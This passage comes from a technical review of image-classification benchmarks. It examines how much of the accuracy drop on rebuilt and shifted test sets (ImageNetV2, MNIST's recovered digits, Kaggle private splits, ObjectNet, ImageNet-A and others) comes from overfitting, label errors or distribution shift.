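The original votes can't be used to detect this bias, because they decided which pictures got in. So Engstrom and colleagues showed both test sets to new annotators, forty per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for a sample of the old validation images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Both figures are higher than in 2019, probably because they admitted only annotators with a good record and paid them more, but the new set had gone from 2 points ahead to more than 4 behind. They also repeated the matching on the 2019 votes with five annotators per picture instead of ten. This widened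 the drop in accuracy from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was responsible.

To correct the comparison, they weighted the ImageNetV2 pictures so that true selection frequency had the same distribution in both sets. Nobody can observe true selection frequency, so they estimated the corrected drop in several ways. Using the forty votes directly reduced it from 11.7 points to 5.7. The jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one vote at a time, reduced it to 4.6. A statistical model of the true frequencies gave their preferred figure of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

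On that estimate, about 8 of the 12 points come from pictures that people accept less readily. Estimates of the remainder range from 3.6 to 5.7 points depending on the method, but most of the known weaknesses probably make them too high. For instance, the correction doesn't account for some annotators being stricter than others. Also, two generations of annotators, whose standards may have differed, accepted the old pictures, while only one has accepted the new ones.

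The 8 points are a real loss of accuracy, since the classifiers did get those pictures wrong. In the equation for splitting a drop, they belong to the distribution gap, and part of that gap now has a known source. The correction undermines the more surprising claim that classifiers lose 12 points on pictures just as clear as the old ones. It also limits how much of the drop equal overfitting could explain. Unless the new pictures are easier in some other respect, test-set overfitting can account for at most the remaining 3.6 points or so.

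The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. For the models that Engstrom and colleagues tested, it lowered the slope from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, which is indistinguishable from 1. A slope of exactly 1 would still mean that progress on the old test set carries over in full. But the range extends down to 0.92, and a slope that low would mean that overfitting had grown by about 2 points over the 26-point gap between AlexNet and the best network of 2018. The rebuilt ImageNet test set is therefore good evidence against a large increase in overfitting, but it does not rule out a small one.

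### The lost MNIST digits

A test set reserved at the start avoids most of these problems, and MNIST, the benchmark of handwritten digits, had one. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits in 1994 but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them in *Cold Case*. The digits came from a larger public collection, so only the exact procedure for cropping, shrinking and centring them was missing. Starting from the published description and a piece of old code, Yadav and Bottou adjusted the procedure until its output matched the known training digits almost pixel for pixel. Then they applied it to the unreleased digits.

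As a check, they also rebuilt the official 10,000 test digits. LeNet-5, a network from the 1990s, had an error rate of 0.82% on the originals and 0.81% on the copies.

| Model trained on MNIST | Error on the 10,000 official digits | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
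| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model tested (three networks combined) | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every model scores 0.1 to 0.4 points lower on the recovered digits than on the official test digits. This comparison would detect overfitting even if it affected every model equally, so after 25 years of heavy use, overfitting inflates official scores by at most a few tenths of a point. Some of the gap may have other causes. The official digits could happen to be slightly easier, which would help every model, and k-nearest neighbours also loses a quarter of a point although it has very little to tune. The split also wasn't perfectly random. High-school students wrote about half of the official test digits, apparently a random sample of their work, but just 48 employees of the US Census Bureau wrote the other half.

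The differences look larger as proportions, since VGG-11 makes over 40% more mistakes on the recovered digits. MNIST is also so easy that scores have little room to be inflated. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the best models get all but a few pathological test digits right. The result is therefore reassuring about long use of one test set, but it doesn't measure the overfitting in ImageNet.

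Yadav and Bottou also explain why the ranking of models stays the same even when the scores change. Suppose one classifier gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and another gets 170 wrong, with 40 digits that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second does. Because both were tested on the same digits, luck in the choice of digits mostly cancels out, and we can conclude with 95% confidence that the second is better, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. The individual error rates are much less certain. After only 50 experiments, the margin on the first classifier's 2% error rate is half a point either way, which is more than the 0.3-point difference between the two. By the same reasoning, the stable ranking on ImageNetV2 is weak evidence about whether the old scores were inflated, and the slope and the retraining experiments are stronger evidence.

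### Public and private rankings on Kaggle

Every Kaggle competition has a reserved test set, which CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lack. The platform randomly splits the test examples into a public and a private part, and entrants submit labels for all of them without knowing which part each example is in. Because both parts come from the same distribution, the difference between a model's public and private accuracy is a direct estimate of test-set overfitting.

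*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied these rankings in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In all but one of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the submissions' private accuracy was close to their public accuracy. The exception was a competition in which robots had to recognise the surface under them, and its organisers confirmed that the public-private split had not been properly random.

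In one of the largest competitions, entrants classified product photographs for the French retailer Cdiscount. It had 5,859 submissions, about 530,000 public test examples and 1.2 million private ones. Even among the top 10% of submissions, which should be the most overfitted, public and private accuracy agreed closely. In a competition run by the insurer Allstate, the public scores of the top 10% were about one point too high. Top submissions had larger gaps between public and private scores when the test set was tiny, as in a competition with 90 public examples, or when thousands of examples came from only seven people.

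Roelofs and colleagues did find some overfitting. In most of the four biggest competitions, there were more large gaps than chance alone would produce. The excess was greatest among the top submissions and smallest among each team's first attempts, as would be expected if teams were tuning to the public score. But with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a trivial gap can be distinguished from chance, and the effects were typically below one percentage point.

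This fits poorly with Kaggle's reputation. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt mention many forum posts from entrants complaining of inflated public scores. Such complaints may well be accurate for competitions with small test sets. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later study of the platform's records, found that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though with considerable variance. It relies on plots of selected competitions and has no statistical test, so it extends the earlier finding to recent years but doesn't strengthen it much.

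Kaggle entrants have a reason to distrust their public scores that ImageNet researchers lacked, because they know a hidden test set will decide the prize. Kaggle competitions are also much shorter than ImageNet's history. Still, they show that thousands of submissions need not produce much overfitting when the test set is large, which makes it hard to believe that overfitting inflated scores on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images by 11 points.

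### The gap between training and test accuracy

*Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022), a broad survey, describes suggestive evidence that popular ImageNet classifiers "show substantial overfitting" to their training sets. The evidence suggests that this overfitting accounts for errors on 20% or more of test cases and has stayed about as large while training accuracy improved. This doesn't contradict Recht and colleagues, who never denied that classifiers overfit their training sets.

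Most of the gap between training and validation accuracy on ImageNet seems to come from training-set overfitting rather than from the different sources of the two sets. In the retraining experiment, ResNet-50 did about equally well on validation images and on held-out training images.

Overfitting to the training images still doesn't explain a drop between two test sets, since the model trained on neither. A hypothetical network might correctly label 96% of its training images, 76% of the validation images and 64% of ImageNetV2. Its training gap is 20 points, and its drop between the test sets is 12. Subtracting its ImageNetV2 accuracy from its training accuracy gives 32 points, which combines the two effects. Rohlfs's comparison involves a separately compiled test set, so it may combine them in the same way.

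Memorising training images can raise a classifier's test score if the test set contains near-copies of them. Recht and colleagues found about 800 near-copies in the old CIFAR-10 test set, 8% of the total, and most classifiers labelled nearly all of them correctly. Without them, a network with 93% accuracy would score 0.6 points lower, a small part of the 8 points that such networks lost on CIFAR-10.1.

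The CIFAR-10 results are also compatible with indirect harm, in which memorising makes a network more sensitive to a change of distribution. Most of those networks fit their training set perfectly, so their error on the old test set equals the gap between their training and test accuracy. Networks with larger gaps lost more accuracy on the new set. The best network had a gap of 1.6 points and lost 2.9, while VGG had a gap of 7 and lost 8.1. But uniformly harder pictures would produce the same pattern even if memorising had no effect. Separating the two explanations would require comparing networks that are equally accurate on the old test set but have memorised different amounts of their training data.

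## Test sets with deliberately different images

Recht and colleagues tried to keep their new pictures as similar to the old ones as possible. Other researchers have deliberately changed the pictures, which can lower accuracy much further. A large drop can be harder to explain than a small one, because changing a photograph's background often also changes its clutter, its difficulty and how well its label fits.

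### ObjectNet

ImageNet's photographs often show objects in their usual surroundings and from a few familiar angles. To avoid this, Barbu and colleagues paid people on Mechanical Turk to photograph objects in their own homes according to random instructions. Each instruction specified one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations of the object. The worker's phone showed a box turning into the required position, with its faces labelled to match parts of the object, such as the front and top of a chair. The box stayed on the camera screen so that the worker could line up the real object with it. Workers saw no example pictures, because examples might have influenced which teapot or chair they chose.

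Nearly 6,000 workers took 95,824 photographs, and 50,000 passed the checks. In 23% of cases the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object, and Barbu and colleagues removed these pictures because models recognise them very easily. They kept pictures that people might find hard to recognise, as long as the worker had followed the instructions. The set covers 313 kinds of household object, but only the 113 that are also ImageNet classes can be used to test an unmodified ImageNet classifier.

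ObjectNet has no training set, and its terms forbid anyone to update a model's parameters on its pictures. When training and test pictures come from the same collection, they can share regularities that a large network picks up but people never notice. Every ObjectNet picture also has a red border one pixel wide, which makes it easier to tell whether the pictures have leaked into a training set. Users remove the border just before testing.

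In 2019, Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on the same 113 classes in ImageNet. Newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap did not narrow.

They attribute the drop to the three things they varied, which were room, camera angle and rotation. For each class, they ranked the four rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the accuracy at each rank over the classes. Accuracy was about 15 points higher in the best room than in the worst. The same procedure gave a gap of 15 points for camera angle and 20 for rotation. When they kept only the more favourable conditions, accuracy returned most of the way to its ImageNet level.

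Ranking the rooms first exaggerates these figures, because some room will score best by luck. A class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. At ResNet-152's accuracy of 29%, a score based on 40 pictures has a standard error of about 7 points, so the best of four rooms would beat the worst by more than ten points on average even if the room made no difference. Keeping only the favourable conditions after seeing the scores has the same flaw. A fairer analysis would choose those conditions using half of the pictures and measure accuracy on the other half.

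Barbu and colleagues also made a one-time exception to their ban on training with ObjectNet. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the images to see how quickly the network would adapt.

| ObjectNet training pictures per class | Accuracy, 113 shared classes | Accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Even with 64 pictures per class, fine-tuning recovered only 21 points on the shared classes, about half of the drop. In a survey the researchers cite, eight pictures per class raised accuracy by an average of about 37 points on eleven other datasets. They conclude that ObjectNet offers few easy cues for a network to pick up. But they retrained only the last layer, so the rest of the network still computed the features it had learned from ImageNet. Those features evidently don't separate household objects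 in odd positions well. Training every layer on such pictures might produce much better results.

### Cropping the picture to the object

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, objected that ObjectNet tests both whether a network can recognise an object and whether it can guess which object in the picture the label refers to. ImageNet pictures usually show one object close up, whereas many ObjectNet pictures show several. Barbu and colleagues had described the ObjectNet pictures as easy in this respect, with centred objects and often little clutter. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures from the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and gave the networks only the contents of the box.

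On the boxes, accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the published figures for whole pictures, which narrowed the drop from 40–45 points to 25–35. When Borji ran his own code on both boxes and whole pictures, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes. The two estimates differ because his networks did worse on whole pictures than those in the original study. He suspects this is because he did not use test-time augmentation, which means running the network on several altered copies of each picture and combining the answers. Among his examples, accuracy rose most for bananas, from 27% to 70%. He estimates that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even if boxes added 30 points to the best published results.

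The gap on the same set of photographs ranges from about 15 to 45 points, depending on cropping and preprocessing, and no single figure is the correct one. Cropping to a box around the object removes clutter and makes the object larger, and ObjectNet and ImageNet differ in both clutter and object size. The score on whole pictures is the better guide to how an app would do when someone points a phone at a messy room, while the score on cropped pictures comes closer to measuring whether a network can recognise a chair lying on its side.

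Cropping can also lower accuracy. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) tested EVA-02, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, on ImageNet's own pictures. It scored 91.4% on whole pictures and 80.6% on tight crops of the largest object. Part of the difference is due to scoring, because an answer for a whole picture counts as correct if it matches any object in it. Still, the two results are consistent with typical surroundings helping a classifier and unusual ones misleading it.

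### Corruptions, drawings and sketches

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, consists of ImageNet validation images that a program has damaged. The damage includes noise, blur, artificial snow, frost and fog, altered brightness or contrast, and heavy compression, at several levels of severity. Every damaged image has an intact original with the same label, so a wrong label or an unusual subject affects both versions. The drop in accuracy between them measures the effect of the damage alone, although severe damage can also destroy information that anyone would need to recognize the subject.

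Borji applied 14 of these corruptions to 1,130 ObjectNet pictures. Three networks from the 2010s did worst on frost, snow, zoom blur and specks of noise, with accuracy below 20% at the middle of three severity levels. Their accuracy on intact ObjectNet pictures was already low, so the corruptions caused only some of these errors.

Current models still lose accuracy on altered pictures, but the most visible changes are not always the most harmful. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. The models answered multiple-choice questions about pictures with 133 kinds and degrees of alteration. Severe darkening lowered their accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild blur like that of patterned glass lowered it by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy more than 39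 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest severity. Some of that drop may come from incorrect labels, since turning a picture upside down can change the right answer to a question about what is on top.

The model Molmo2-8B had the largest single loss, falling 33.9 points from 88.4% on intact pictures. It would have scored 40% from the questions alone, so this alteration removed 70% of the benefit of seeing the picture. These results are for answering questions and may not carry over to assigning one of 1,000 labels.

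Two other test sets replace photographs with artwork. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, embroidery and toys, according to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026). ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes with 50,889 images. Its makers searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name and accepted only black-and-white results, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

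Both sets test whether a classifier can recognise an object without its usual colours and textures. But a sketch of a golden retriever is not a copy of any ImageNet photograph, so pose, subject and label quality change along with the style. A pencil drawing may also leave out the coat colour that distinguishes two breeds of dog, which makes the task harder for people too.

ImageNet itself contains a few renditions. Volkov and colleagues identified 410 among the validation images that show a single kind of object. EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, was 9.8 points less accurate on these renditions than on all images in that group. For GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, the difference was 2.3 points. With 410 images the margin of error is about 4 points, so only EfficientNetV2's drop is clearly more than chance. A classifier can evidently do badly on renditions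 from its own benchmark's distribution, but these are too rare there to affect its average score much.

### Photographs chosen because a model failed

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. According to *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026), the dataset's makers filtered pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, keeping a photograph only if ResNet-50 networks misclassified it and gave the correct class a confidence below 15%. People recognise about 90% of the photographs.

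ResNet-50 scores close to zero on this set because the set's makers removed the pictures it classified correctly. This filter also lowers the scores of other networks if they tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues' figures show how large this effect can be. Their ImageNet models had an average accuracy of 75.6%, and in a typical pair, exactly one model was right on 15% of the images. The first model was wrong and the second was right on half of these, or 7.5% of all images.

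Suppose someone collects new photographs from ImageNet's distribution and keeps only those the first model mislabels, which make up 24.4% of the total. The second model would label about 31% of these correctly (7.5 out of every 24.4). Its accuracy would fall by 45 points, as much as on ObjectNet, even though every photograph came from the original source. A raw drop on ImageNet-A combines this selection effect with the effect of whatever is unusual about the photographs, and the two effects can't be separated using the score alone.

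The set can still show that earlier networks' failures were not inevitable if a later model recognises most of the photographs, since the pictures must then contain enough information to classify. It can also test whether training a model to resist one kind of change helps it with another. Some versions of CLIP, a family of models trained to match web images with their captions, were trained further to resist tiny pixel changes designed to fool them. Jia and colleagues found that these versions classified only 34% of ImageNet-A correctly, less than ordinary CLIP did.

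### When the label is the problem

A classifier can also lose points for a correct answer. Volkov and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with help from several models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet class. A third of the images contain objects from more than one class. For example, one image labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff instead.

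Corrected labels help some models much more than others. In an earlier study of 625 classes, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, 2026) found that correcting the labels raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02's stayed at about 90%. EVA-02's lead shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7.

One explanation is that a network trained on ImageNet also learns how ImageNet's labellers went wrong. The later figures from Volkov and colleagues let us estimate how often a network repeats those errors. EVA-02 gives the original label for about 43,940 of the 48,114 images that contain an ImageNet object. At most 42,570 of these original labels are correct, so EVA-02 must have given the same wrong label as ImageNet on at least 1,370 or so images. That is a third of the 4,150 wrongly labelled images in this group, and it adds nearly 3 points to EVA-02's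 benchmark accuracy. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 does not require any shared errors.

Some of the 1,370 are probably natural mistakes, such as confusing two species of snake that look almost identical. The rest would be overfitting in the loose sense, because matching ImageNet's labelling habits would not help on pictures that other people labelled by different rules.

The newer test sets also have label errors. Borji found a wrongly labelled pillow, skirt and tray in ObjectNet, as well as classes that are easy to confuse, such as bath towels and dishrags. To estimate how common such errors are, Volkov and colleagues looked at pictures on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, a model trained on web images and text, gave the same answer. On ImageNet, these shared answers conflict with the corrected labels 2% to 5% of the time, depending on the classes. They conflict more often with the official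 labels of the newer sets, and Volkov and colleagues count the excess as mislabelled pictures.

| Test set | Pictures | Estimated minimum of wrong labels | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet, shared classes | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |

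These are minimum figures only if the two models are as reliable on the new pictures as on the old ones. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a classifier got wrong. If both models make the same mistake more often on these photographs, the method counts their mistakes as label errors.

Volkov and colleagues also conclude that the newer sets amplify ImageNet's errors, because their rate of conflict is 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's. But this compares the newer sets' uncorrected labels with ImageNet's corrected ones. ImageNet's original labels were wrong about 12% of the time, so the newer sets may be no worse than ImageNet was before correction. This matters because label errors widen a drop in accuracy only if they are more common in the new set than in the old one, or lower the classifier's measured accuracy more there.

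### Telling the causes apart

A classifier can score lower on one of these sets because the image statistics have changed, as with unusual backgrounds or textures. The pictures may also be harder for anyone to classify, the labels may be ambiguous or mismatched, or the classifier may have overfit. Testing each explanation requires a different control.

To isolate the effect of image statistics, researchers need to change one property and keep the rest, as ImageNet-C does by pairing each damaged picture with its original. They also need to measure difficulty independently of the classifier, for example by people's accuracy on the same pictures or the time people need to recognise them. In a preliminary test, seven people scored about 95% on ObjectNet. Borji points out that they were naming the objects present in a scene, which is a different task from the classifier's, and that he could recognise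 many objects only after careful study.

Annotators can find label problems by relabeling a sample and accepting any correct answer. Cropping also helps when a picture contains several objects, but it changes the image too. Rebuilding the test set controls for test-set overfitting, and results on ImageNetV2 show that such overfitting could account for a few points at most, far less than the 40-point drop on ObjectNet. Even AlexNet, which predates most of the tuning, had a drop of this size. Training-set overfitting could still be an indirect cause, as it could for the drop on CIFAR-10.1.

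Cropping accounts for at least 10 to 15 points of the drop on ObjectNet (2019). The rest comes from a mix of odd viewpoints and rotations, unusual rooms, generally harder pictures and some bad labels, and no published control separates all of these. Most of the drop is therefore due to the distribution gap, but that term covers several different problems.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The scores reported when these test sets were released no longer describe the best models. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced an image model of the same name, compares large networks by training only the final layer of each on ImageNet. It then tests the resulting classifiers on the other test sets without further training.

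| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% | 80.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 81.7% | 66.4% |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 77.1% | 75.6% | 64.0% | 71.6% | 69.7% |
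| Franca | 84.8% | 75.3% | 67.6% | 49.5% | 56.5% | 54.5% |

PEcore scores 9 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, compared with the drop of 40 to 45 points in 2019. The comparison is rough because the 2019 figure used the same 113 classes for both test sets, while PEcore's ImageNet score covers all 1,000. PEcore also scores 8 points lower on ImageNetV2, which was built to match ImageNet, so its drop there is now nearly as large as on ObjectNet, which was built to be different.

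On ImageNet-A, PEcore almost matches its own ImageNet accuracy and the 90% that people achieve, so most of the photographs must be recognisable and have usable labels. ImageNet-R looks even easier than ImageNet, but it has only 200 classes. ImageNet-Sketch has all 1,000, and the best models still score about 17 points lower on it than on ImageNet. *DINOv3* reports error on ImageNet-C, so lower is better. The DINOv3 model does best with 19.6 and Franca worst with 40.0.

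Web-DINO and Franca are only 1.1 points apart on ImageNet but 15 points apart on ObjectNet. The drop in accuracy must therefore depend on how a model was built and trained as well as on the test set, because two models with similar ImageNet scores should lose about the same amount if ObjectNet were equally hard for every classifier. The test sets may also have become more familiar, since models trained on huge collections of web images could have seen many sketches and oddly placed objects.

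Newer tests look for weaknesses that these averages can hide. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, study objects in unusual company, using COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. They measure how typical a pair of objects a and b is by

NPMI(a, b) = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] / −log p(a, b)

where p is the share of photographs that contain the object or pair. The score is 0 if the objects appear together as often as chance predicts, and it approaches 1 if they always appear together. If toasters were in 1% of photographs, microwaves in 2% and both in 0.5%, the score would be 0.61. For each kind of object, Gairola and colleagues compared photographs that include one of its typical partners with photographs that include an atypical one, and left out any that had both.

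Across five families of models, including vision-language models and detectors, which also locate objects, scores were 5 to 11 points lower when objects appeared in unusual combinations. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more training data did not consistently help. Both the typical and atypical photographs are in-distribution for a detector trained on COCO, so it can fail on unusual combinations without any change of dataset. Because atypical photographs could also be harder for other reasons, such as smaller objects, Gairola and colleagues generated 5,523 artificial scenes in which they controlled the objects. Some of these scenes paired objects that never appear together in COCO's training photographs, such as a toaster and a giraffe. Blinded tests with people confirmed that flaws in the artificial images did not explain the gaps on those scenes.

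General-purpose chat models do worse on ImageNet than the best classifiers. Volkov and colleagues found that, with corrected labels, GPT-5.4 scored 77.6% and EVA-02 scored 91.4%. Part of that difference may come from how chat models are tested, because a program has to match their free-form answers to class names. Kisel and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, scored 52.8% when it had to choose from a list of all 1,000 names and any other answer counted as wrong. It scored 70.6% when it could answer freely and a program picked the class name closest in meaning.

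*AdaLoop* (2026) reports how some of the newest chat models did on visual puzzles, such as counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the puzzles in the set labelled in-distribution and 80.6% in the one labelled out-of-distribution. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%. These models were tested without any training on the benchmark's tasks, so the first set is not known to be closer to their training data than the second. They may have done worse on the second set only because it is harder.

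## Accuracy patterns across hundreds of models

Web-DINO and Franca score almost the same on ImageNet but 15 points apart on ObjectNet. Such pairs used to be rare. Researchers who tested hundreds of classifiers on pairs of test sets mostly found that a model's accuracy on one closely predicts its accuracy on the other, a pattern called accuracy on the line. A model that had overfitted to the old test set more than other models should score lower on the new one than this pattern predicts.

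### Fitting the line

Each model is a dot on a scatter plot, with its in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the OOD test set on the vertical axis. A model that was equally accurate on both would lie on the diagonal. Researchers then fit a line through the dots and measure each dot's distance from that line.

On ordinary axes the pattern is usually a curve, because accuracy stops at 0% and 100%. A ten-point gain removes a fifth of the mistakes when it starts from 50%, but ten-elevenths of them when it starts from 89%. Researchers therefore stretch both ends of each axis. The logit scale replaces an accuracy p with log(p/(1 − p)). The probit scale replaces it with Φ⁻¹(p), the point with a fraction p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left.

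On ImageNetV2, a straight line predicts accuracy better on probit axes than on ordinary ones. On ordinary axes, the line through AlexNet and the best network of 2018 gives an expected accuracy of 21.1% for Fisher vectors, which scored 24.1%. This would make an obsolete method look unusually robust. On probit axes, the line through the same two networks gives 25.3%, so the error shrinks from 3 points to about 1. Mania and Sra (2020) made the same comparison for 66 ImageNet models in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* The largest error was 4.4 points on ordinary axes and 1 point on probit axes.

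### Effective robustness

A model can do well on new pictures simply because it is a better classifier overall. To separate this from robustness, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

Here β is a curve, fitted only to standard models, that gives the expected OOD accuracy for a given in-distribution accuracy. Standard models are those trained on the ImageNet training set with no special technique for robustness.

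They illustrate the idea with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both, but it loses 14 points where A loses 5. The probit line through AlexNet and the best network of 2018 can serve as β. It gives β(80%) = 68.7% and β(90%) = 81.6%, so

ρ(A) = 75 − 68.7 = +6.3 points

ρ(B) = 76 − 81.6 = −5.6 points

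High effective robustness doesn't make a model useful. Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy when a technique is added to a given model. One of their tests scored each model on the frame it handled worst in each group of neighbouring video frames. On one dataset of this kind, networks trained to resist tiny pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet ResNet-50 models trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than ResNet-50 without this training.

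### How closely models follow the line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, most of them artificial changes such as blur and noise. For the standard models, a straight-line relationship with ImageNet accuracy explained practically all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet (0.95). On single frames from two video collections, r² was 0.95 and 0.83. On ImageNet-A, the line bent near ResNet-50's accuracy. Weaker models scored close to chance, and accuracy rose steeply among stronger ones. This is expected, since the images were chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong.

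Most techniques meant to make models robust left them on the line for newly collected photographs, even when they improved accuracy on artificially damaged images. The main exceptions had trained on much more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had a ρ of 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had a ρ of 1.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures had a ρ of −0.23, so more data alone was not enough. CLIP also lies above the line, as *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes.

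*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to vision transformers. The table gives some of its results on probit axes.

| Training data | OOD test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, pictures from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
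| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues count the wildlife results among the linear trends, but an R² of 0.536 leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. They found no precise trend on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue samples in which models look for tumours. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. Much of the difference between the hospitals' samples comes from how each hospital stains and photographs tissue.

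### Evidence about overfitting

Test-set overfitting moves a model's dot to the right, because it inflates only the old score. Suppose a network's true ImageNet accuracy is 77%, but years of tuning have raised its test score to 80%. It would score about 65% on ImageNetV2, below the 69% expected from the line for a test score of 80%. If such overfitting had grown over the years, later models would fall further below the line set by earlier ones, whereas they would stay on it if the distribution gap were stable.

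ImageNet models up to 2020 stayed on the line. *DINOv3* provides a later check because it compared six networks in 2025 that had no influence on the older results. Their ImageNetV2 accuracies are 0.7 to 2.0 points above the probit line through AlexNet and the best network of 2018, assuming both sources used the same version of ImageNetV2. All six were trained on other images before their final layer was trained on ImageNet, which may have raised their ImageNetV2 accuracies and hidden a little overfitting. Still, they show no sign of the growing shortfall that overfitting would cause.

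Like the ImageNetV2 slope, the fitted line can't reveal overfitting that inflated every score equally. It would also hide inflation that rose smoothly with accuracy, because researchers fit β to the models suspected of overfitting.

The plots are more informative about overfitting to the training set. The CIFAR-10.1 results left open whether memorising training pictures makes a network more sensitive to a change of distribution. Miller and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the training pictures, and also tested networks after every pass through the full training set. A network trained for long on a small subset usually memorises it, while one stopped early on the full set memorises much less. Both kinds fell on the same line (R² = 0.99), so networks with equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 did about equally well on CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set. Memorising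 therefore seems to lower accuracy on both test sets without causing an extra drop from the shift. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments varied memorising only by changing the amount of data and training.

A correlation also reveals little about what makes up the distribution gap. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 without further training, limiting their answers to the matching classes. Nothing in these networks' training favoured the old CIFAR-10 test set over the new one. Their accuracies formed a second line, closer to the diagonal than the line for networks trained on CIFAR-10 but still below it. So part of the usual drop seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, which would be overfitting in the loose sense, and part from the new pictures being harder for current methods. Nobody had tuned the ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10's test set either,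 so the distance between the lines could include some test-set overfitting.

### Why the accuracies line up

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues limits how far accuracy can fall but doesn't explain why the drops are so regular. Mania and Sra trace the regularity to similarity between models. Suppose three models are 60%, 70% and 80% accurate, and each recognises every picture that a weaker one does. Then all three recognise 60% of the pictures, only the better two recognise another 10%, and only the best recognises a further 10%.

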